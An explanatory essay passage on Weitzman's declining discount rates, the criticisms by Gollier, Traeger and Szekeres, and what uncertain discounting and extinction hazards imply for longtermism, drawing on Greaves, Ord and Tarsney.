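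| 200 | 0.000006 | 0.004 | 0.25 |

The horizon rate is about 1% at 50 years and 0.3% at 1,000 years, although the expected return is 6%. Weitzman attributes the gap to a "fear factor". If the return were 0.4%, people would consume one-fifteenth as much today as they would at 6%. With η = 3, an extra unit of consumption would then be worth 15³, or 3,375, times as much to them. Returns below 1% have a probability of about 1 in 200, but they get about half the weight in the adjusted average.

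A higher η lowers the discount rate here, whereas it raises the rate in the Ramsey rule with a given growth rate. Weitzman takes the return on capital as given and lets people choose how fast consumption grows, so η affects the discount rate mainly through their fear of scenarios in which capital earns little.

The formula is too sensitive to η to give usable discount rates. At 200 years, the discount factor is 0.125 if η is 2.5, 0.25 if it is 3 and 0.5 if it is 3.5. Once η reaches μ²/σ², which is 4 in this example, a benefit at any date counts in full. With the mean and standard deviation of the survey replies, that threshold is about 1.8, below the η = 2 that Nordhaus used.

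Much of the effect comes from the assumption that everyone learns the permanent return overnight and cuts consumption immediately. Weitzman called this "very extreme, to put it mildly". If the news arrived after T years, he would multiply his discount factors by an ordinary discount factor for those T years, which would weaken the effect without removing it. The effect also depends on zero pure time preference, since impatient people would leave more of the hardship to their descendants.

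### Gollier's later criticism

Gollier did not regard his joint paper with Weitzman as a general defence of gamma discounting. In *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (2014), he argues that no social preference within standard expected utility theory supports the method in general. For any way of valuing consumption, one can describe an economy in which averaging discount factors over future interest rates gives the wrong answer.

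He begins by assuming that planners are neutral about risk, which seems to justify taking a simple average. But in the Ramsey rule, risk neutrality means η = 0, so the interest rate equals pure time preference and doesn't depend on growth. The rate is then not uncertain, and there is nothing to average. Rates are uncertain only if people dislike risk, and such people care whether money arrives in good times or bad.

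Suppose a project will pay a fixed sum in 60 years, and a planner intends to borrow against it in year 30. If growth has been poor and is likely to stay poor, interest rates in year 30 will be low and the planner can borrow a lot. The loan is therefore largest when people most need the money. Gamma discounting leaves out the value of this insurance, so the gamma rate is too high when shocks to growth persist.

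In one of Gollier's examples, η is 2 and yearly growth has a standard deviation of 4%. The average growth rate is uncertain, with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1%, and people learn about it gradually. The correct horizon rate at 100 years is 1.68%, but gamma discounting gives 2.51%, which values a benefit 100 years away at less than half its correct value. In another example, people learn the permanent growth rate only in year 30. The correct rate is then 2.7% at 60 years and 1.4% at 180 years, while gamma discounting gives 3.7% and 1.9%.

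The method is exact in some special cases. One is an economy in which people learn everything about future growth immediately but cannot change what they consume today, like farmers who must eat this year's harvest before it rots. The method then works for any η, whereas Gollier and Weitzman had to assume logarithmic utility because their savers could react to the news. Both cases meet the same condition, which is that when the news arrives, an extra unit of consumption is equally valuable whatever the news is.

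Gollier's criticism weakens the claim that a schedule can be derived from interest rates alone, including schedules based on bond yields, such as Newell and Pizer's. It does not weaken the case for a declining rate. Gollier himself concludes that Weitzman was "mostly right, but for the wrong reasons", because persistent growth shocks justify a declining rate directly. But his result depends on that persistence. If high interest rates tended to coincide with low consumption, the gamma rate would be too low.

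### Safe projects and risky ones

Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, thinks that Gollier and Weitzman's joint resolution hides what was puzzling. He objects that one can support almost any discounting formula by adjusting the probabilities differently for each date. But marginal utilities determine the adjustments, so Gollier and Weitzman could not choose them freely, and Traeger's own model gives the same declining rate for a safe project. His objection is better understood as a request for a clearer explanation.

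Traeger separates uncertainty about the economy from uncertainty about the project. If a project's payoff is safe but economic growth is persistently uncertain, the payoff becomes more attractive the further in the future it is, because it will arrive even in scenarios where people are poor. The return that such a project must earn therefore falls as the time until the payoff increases. Traeger calls this the Weitzman effect.

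If the economy's growth is known and a small project is equally likely to earn 1% or 7% a year for a century, each unit invested becomes either 2.7 or 1,097, an average of 550. A safe project would have to earn 6.3% a year to match that average, and more over a longer period, which is the Gollier effect. This rising rate measures how hard it is for a safe project to compete with a risky one, so it is not a reason to care less about the distant future. Both effects make long-term investments more valuable.

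The Gollier effect disappears when the risky return is the return on capital in the whole economy, because everyone is then rich in the scenario with the huge payoff and benefits little from additional wealth. Traeger adds that a project growing exponentially may not stay small relative to the economy, so a rising rate is harder to justify over long periods.

### The charge of a mathematical error

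Szabolcs Szekeres, an independent researcher, rejects the declining rate altogether. *Governments Should Not Use Declining Discount Rates in Project Analysis* (Szekeres 2015) starts from the textbook definition of present value as the sum that would grow into the future amount if invested today. If the interest rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, $1 grows to an average of $11,017 in 200 years. The present value of $11,017 should therefore be $1, but Weitzman's method gives $746.

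Szekeres then invests the $746, which grows to an average of $8.2 million. A planner who follows Weitzman should apparently be indifferent between $11,017 and $8.2 million at the same date, and anyone could profit at such a planner's expense. On this view, the correct discount factor is one divided by the average growth factor, and the rate rises with time. Szekeres extended the criticism to the survey in *Correcting the Error in Gamma Discounting* (2020) and still calls the declining rate a fallacy in *Social Discount Rate Dilemmas in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026).

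The average of the discount factors is indeed not equal to one divided by the average growth factor. But dividing by the average growth factor is Gollier's future-value rule, so the definition assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

The money pump fails when we account for who gets the money. The $746 grows to about $5,500 if the rate is 1% and to $16.4 million if it is 5%. That is $5,500 less than the certain $11,017 in the poor scenario and $16.4 million more in the rich one. In Gollier and Weitzman's model with logarithmic utility, people in the rich scenario consume about 3,000 times as much in year 200, so an extra dollar is worth about one three-thousandth as much to them, and the loss and the gain cancel exactly. The planner is indifferent between the safe sum and the gamble because they have equal value, so there are no inconsistent preferences to exploit.

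Szekeres objects that risk aversion cannot solve a puzzle about risk-neutral investors. The objection is fair for a private investor who wants only the highest average sum of money in year 200. Such an investor should use future values. But a government is trying to improve people's lives, and how much a sum of money does that depends on how rich those people are.

Greaves reports "a widespread consensus" that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, although participants in the debate differ considerably on why and under exactly what conditions. Gollier, however, wrote in 2014 that the literature had reached no consensus on whether declining rates are efficient. The models support a conclusion like Weitzman's where benefits are safe and uncertainty about growth persists, but they give much less support to any particular schedule of rates.

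### When later planners change the plan

A declining rate can also lead planners to make decisions that their successors will predictably reverse, even if nothing about the project or the economy changes. Under Weitzman's recommended schedule, the rate between years 100 and 105 is 1%. A project that costs $100 in year 100 and pays $110 in year 105 passes today, since it needs to pay only about $105. But if officials in year 100 restart the schedule, they will discount the next five years at 4%. The project must then pay about $122, so they cancel it.

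The case is different if the schedule declines because nobody knows whether the return on capital will be 1% or 7%. Officials in year 100 will have seen a century of returns. If those returns show that the rate is 7%, they should cancel, because the $100 could grow to $142 elsewhere by year 105. If the rate is 1%, they should go ahead. Officials who cancel would be responding to new information, as today's planner would want. If free to leave the decision open, the planner would plan for this from the start.

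Greaves says that time inconsistency does arise when the rate declines because of uncertainty of Weitzman's kind. Gollier says that a declining schedule is consistent if it comes from expected utility with constant pure time preference. Who is right depends on what later officials do. If they update their beliefs and keep the same preferences, they have no reason to reverse a plan that already allowed for what they might learn. If they restart the schedule at 4% after a century of evidence that the rate is 1%, they are ignoring what they have learned. Averaging present values afresh at each date can cause reversals even without new information, because it changes the date at which money counts equally in every scenario. Traeger notes that Hepburn and Groom had already pointed out this problem.

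Learning does not help when the rate declines because people have different values. The members of Millner and Heal's committees know one another's views from the start, and later committees still abandon the earlier plans. A government could prevent these reversals by attaching its rates to calendar years, so that a rate set today for 2126 would still apply then. But it would have to keep that rate even if a century of returns showed it was wrong, unless it could revise the forecasts behind the rate without reopening the ethical compromise.

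## What the argument does for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), base it on the claims that the future will, in expectation, contain a vast number of sentient beings and that people today can make that future better. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the Earth alone will stay habitable for roughly another billion years.

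A constant discount rate removes almost all of the far future's value. Ord notes in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) that pure time preference of 1% a year makes a billion years of damage, starting five centuries from now, less bad than one year of the same damage today. If uncertainty pushes the rate down toward its lowest possible value, as Weitzman argued, this obstacle to longtermism seems to disappear, but that depends on whether one is discounting money, the chance that future people will exist, or their wellbeing.

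### Money

Weitzman's respondents gave rates for goods and services. Much of such a rate is the growth term in the Ramsey rule, which accounts for an extra dollar benefiting people less as they get richer. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that this term is irrelevant to preventing extinction. Extinction would deprive future people of their whole lives, not an extra dollar, and if they are rich they have more to lose. An analyst could still measure the loss in money, but the monetary value of a life would then rise as people got richer, which would offset the growth term.

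The 2001 survey figures therefore do not apply to extinction. A respondent who answered 5% may have had no pure time preference and simply expected fast growth. One who answered 1% may have expected slow growth and not been especially concerned about later generations.

Even for money, a discount rate that falls to zero does not by itself make the far future dominate. Take a benefit of the same size every year for ever. Under the gamma formula, its total value, measured in years of present benefit, is

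μ/(μ² − σ²)

With μ = 4% and σ = 3%, the discount factor summed over all future time comes to about 57 years, compared with 25 at a constant 4%. About 40% of the total lies beyond year 100, 9% beyond year 1,000 and 1.5% beyond year 10,000. The total is finite because the discount factor shrinks fast enough, even though the discount rate approaches zero.

The total is infinite if σ is at least as large as μ, because the gamma curve then puts so much weight on rates near zero. It is also infinite if the yearly benefit grows fast enough, and with these figures linear growth is enough.

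Weitzman's stepped schedule also gives an infinite total, because its rate is exactly zero after year 300. Until then it nearly matches the formula, but the two imply opposite conclusions about whether the far future dominates. The survey cannot show which is right, because the difference depends on how one extends the curve beyond any date the respondents are likely to have had in mind.

### The chance that people will exist

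Someone who gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight, whenever they live, should still allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. Greaves explains that Stern accepted the ethical case against pure time preference and set δ at 0.1% a year to account for the risk of extinction. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the next century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years.

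Nobody knows the true hazard, however. Suppose that 0.1% and 0.01% a year are equally likely:

| Years from now | Chance of survival at 0.1% | Chance at 0.01% | Average chance | Chance at the average hazard, 0.055% | Yearly hazard, given survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.947 | 0.946 | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.036% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.607 | 0.307 | 0.064 | 0.011% |
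| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.184 | 0.004 | 0.010% |

Humanity would survive for 1,000 years on average at the higher hazard and 10,000 at the lower one, so its expected survival is 5,500 years. Averaging the hazards first would give only about 1,800 years.

This version of Weitzman's argument avoids the puzzle about present and future values. The probability of surviving to a given year is the average of the survival probabilities under each possible hazard rate, weighted by how likely each rate is. This follows from probability theory and does not depend on a choice of date. With money, one could also average growth factors, which are the inverses of discount factors. There is no competing average for survival, because the inverse of a survival probability is not the probability of anything.

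The hazard in the last column falls because, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, survival is evidence that the hazard is low. After 1,000 years without extinction, the probability of the lower hazard would have risen from 50% to 71%.

However, a long expected future is not enough to make reducing the risk of extinction valuable. If the hazard is constant, removing all risk for the next hundred years delays the same hazard by a century, which adds exactly 100 years to expected survival. The gain is the same whether the hazard is 0.1% or 0.01%, because a lower hazard makes the expected future longer but also makes extinction during those hundred years less likely, and the two effects cancel. The gain is therefore also 100 years when the hazard is uncertain.

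Averaging over hazards raises the value of a permanent reduction. Permanently halving both possible hazards would double expected survival from 5,500 to 11,000 years. Averaging also matters a great deal if the hazard is high now and may become much lower later.

### Whether the danger will pass

Many longtermists think humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential) is unusually high but will fall if humanity gets through it. In *The Precipice*, Ord put this risk at about one in six over the next century.

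The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. Without it, a high estimate of the risk counts against longtermism, because a civilisation saved from one catastrophe will probably soon face another. Tarsney adds that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the threats that cause concern today, so new technology may well bring more. Old threats may also persist, because nuclear weapons and advanced AI have to be controlled indefinitely, and dangerous technologies tend to become cheaper and easier to get.

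Suppose humanity faces a one-in-six risk of extinction this century and a 1-in-10,000 risk each year after that. Its expected survival is about 8,400 years. At roughly today's annual number of births, that means about a trillion more people, a tiny fraction of what a billion years would allow.

The reply from Weitzman's reasoning is that the calculation treats the long-run hazard as known, when it might fall almost to zero. Better technology could protect people from natural disasters and pandemics, and settlements in space could survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what it should, could block attacks by misaligned AI and help enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction.

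If the risk in such a stable state were one in a million per century, a civilisation that reached it would last 100 million years on average. Suppose that humanity, if it survives this century, has a 50% chance of reaching that state and otherwise faces the hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year. Its expected survival is then about 42 million years. With a 1% chance, it is still about 840,000 years, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance would double the original 8,400 years. Doubt about the stable state divides the expected length of the future by a constant factor rather than shrinking it exponentially.

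This raises the stakes of the present century. With a lasting hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, removing this century's one-in-six risk adds about 1,700 years to expected survival. With a 1% chance of the stable state, removing that risk adds about 168,000 years.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who applies a single best guess of the long-run hazard for ever. It is less conclusive about how safe the future could become. Misaligned AI might still pose a risk of 1% or more per century even in a world with aligned AI. On the other hand, a rogue system would be vastly outnumbered if the economy and armed forces already ran on trustworthy AI. There is little evidence for either view. The exact level of safety matters, because if the stable state carried a risk of one in a thousand per century, a 1% chance of reaching it would add less than 1,000 years to humanity's expected survival.

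### Uncertainty about pure time preference

The argument looks strongest when applied to pure time preference, since zero was the most common answer among the experts Drupp and his colleagues surveyed. But applying it this way requires treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Greaves reports that the main opponents of this approach think either that moral uncertainty doesn't affect what one ought to do, or that one should act on the moral view one finds most probable. Under the second rule, someone with 51% credence in a 1% rate and 49% in a zero rate would discount at 1% for ever.

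Those who do average must decide how to compare the views. Suppose that rates of zero and 1% are equally credible. If a unit of wellbeing today counts equally on both views, the average discount factor never falls below one half, and a billion years of future wellbeing keeps about half its undiscounted value. If a unit in year 1,000 counts equally on both views, wellbeing today is worth 22,000 times as much on the 1% view as on the zero-rate view, and the average discount factor for year 1,000 falls from about 0.5 to 0.00009.

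The puzzle about present and future values arises again here. Gollier and Weitzman's solution does not work this time, because it appeals to how much an extra unit of consumption adds to people's wellbeing, and this disagreement is about how much the wellbeing itself matters.

Equating the views today is the more natural choice, because people who disagree about the year 3000 can still agree about how bad a headache is now. Tarsney observes that any way of matching moral theories that seems plausible for small everyday choices is likely to let the enormous numbers in the far future outweigh every other consideration. Giving each view the same total amount at stake would prevent this. Over a billion years with a constant population, the zero-rate total is ten million times the 1% total, so this method would scale the zero-rate view down by that factor. The far future would then get about half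 of the overall weight instead of nearly all. Without an agreed method of comparison, Weitzman's argument is much less secure for time preference than for extinction hazards.

### Infinite harm

In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2011) drew an extreme conclusion from uncertainty about time preference. He guessed that the right rate lies between zero and about 1%, but added that "nobody really knows". He combined this with uncertainty about how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. In his model, the warming equals a constant divided by 1 − f, where f measures how strongly feedbacks such as water vapour amplify the initial warming. If f might be very close to 1, extreme warming is likely enough to make the variance of the long-run temperature infinite.

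He assumed that the harm grows with the square of the warming and that wealth does not reduce it. The worst warming would take an extremely long time to arrive, so the expected harm is finite if the rate of time preference is positive and known with certainty. He proved that even a slight credence in rates near zero makes the expected harm infinite.

The theorem requires more credence near zero than Weitzman assumed. In his model, the probability density of the rate starts at zero and rises linearly with the rate. He showed that the quantity being averaged grows without limit as the rate approaches zero and f approaches 1, but an unbounded quantity can have a finite average, and this one does. Expected harm per year grows only with the logarithm of time, so for a small rate δ the discounted total is roughly proportional to ln(1/δ)/δ. Multiplying by a density proportional to δ leaves ln(1/δ),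 and the area under that curve near zero is finite.

If the probability density of the discount rate is positive at zero, for instance because all rates between 0% and 1% are equally likely, then even a constant yearly harm has an infinite expected total, even without extreme warming. But this total grows very slowly. A thousand years of constant harm counts as much as 288 years of present harm, and a billion years as much as only 1,670. With a 10% credence that the rate is exactly zero, a billion years counts as much as at least 100 million. The far future therefore dominates over any realistic period only if there is some credence in a rate of exactly zero, or extremely close to it.

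Weitzman called his model "reverse engineered" and advised readers to replace infinity with "some uncomfortably big number". Ruling out rates below 0.1% or ignoring everything after 200 years makes the total finite, but its size then depends on an arbitrary cutoff. Some economists see infinite totals as a reason to adopt a positive rate of time preference. Greaves thinks the best practical answer comes from the economist Partha Dasgupta, who points out that an arbitrarily small rate would be enough to make the total finite. Such a rate would hardly reduce the weight of the next billion years.

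### When the discount rate cancels out

Some choices about the far future do not depend on time preference. Suppose a new technology would multiply everyone's quality of life by k forever, but humanity has a probability s of surviving its introduction. If V is the discounted value of the future without the technology, the expected value of the future with it is s × k × V. The gamble is worth taking if s is greater than 1/k, whatever discount factors are used to calculate V.

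Ord generalised this result from a model by the economist Charles Jones, who was weighing the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of extinction. The result holds for any pattern of population growth and later extinction risk, provided the choice does not change them. A technology that made life ten times better would justify an extinction risk of up to 90%, if the only alternative were never to have it. Ord notes that a slower, more careful route to the same technology may be far better. The discount rate does affect how long a delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

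### Whether anyone can make a lasting difference

A low discount rate makes benefits in the far future count for more, but it does not show that anyone can predictably bring them about. Tarsney cites research in which experts' political predictions grew less accurate over five years, falling toward chance but staying significantly better than it. He also finds few historical examples of people successfully predicting the effects of their actions even centuries ahead.

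To show how much this matters, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He assumes, very cautiously, that if humanity devoted all its work to reducing this risk for the next thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. In proportion, $1 million would raise that chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

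The benefit of a successful intervention may not last for ever. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation it saved, or another intelligent species could have evolved to take humanity's place if humanity had died out. The yearly rate of such events works like a discount rate on the benefit.

If humanity stays on Earth and its total wellbeing remains at today's level, spending on extinction risk does more good than spending on public health only if this rate is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. Averaging over possible rates does little to strengthen the case for extinction spending, because Tarsney ends this scenario after 500 million years, and even a rate of zero makes that spending only six times as good as public health. Extinction spending therefore has the higher expected value only if we assign a probability of at least one in six to a negligible rate.

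The result changes if humanity settles other stars, because the number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time. If settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold rises to about 1 in 7,400 a year, and even small credences have a large effect. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such settlement and, given settlement, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is no more than one in a million a year, reducing extinction risk is at least 47 times as good as public health.

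Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives this challenge if one maximises expected value, but he worries that it relies on tiny probabilities. On his cautious assumptions, the advantage of the extinction spending could depend on a chain of events with a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. Many philosophers doubt that such remote possibilities should decide what people do, although they have not agreed on a better rule. The same doubt applies to Weitzman's 1998 proposition, since the lowest rate eventually dominates however improbable it is.

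The worry is less serious for someone who thinks a safe, stable future is reasonably likely, because their expectation of a long future then doesn't depend on a tiny credence. A single donor's chance of making the difference may still be tiny, but that is much less true of a large government or of humanity acting together. Tarsney also notes that his estimate of what $1 million can achieve may be far too low, and he cites a published estimate that implies an effect about five million times larger.

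The longtermist case is harder to make for other ways of improving the far future, such as reforming institutions or values. Later generations can undo such reforms or might have made them anyway, whereas extinction is very hard to reverse. Tarsney therefore expects the benefits of these reforms to fade faster than those of preventing extinction, so they may not last even if the extinction hazard is low.
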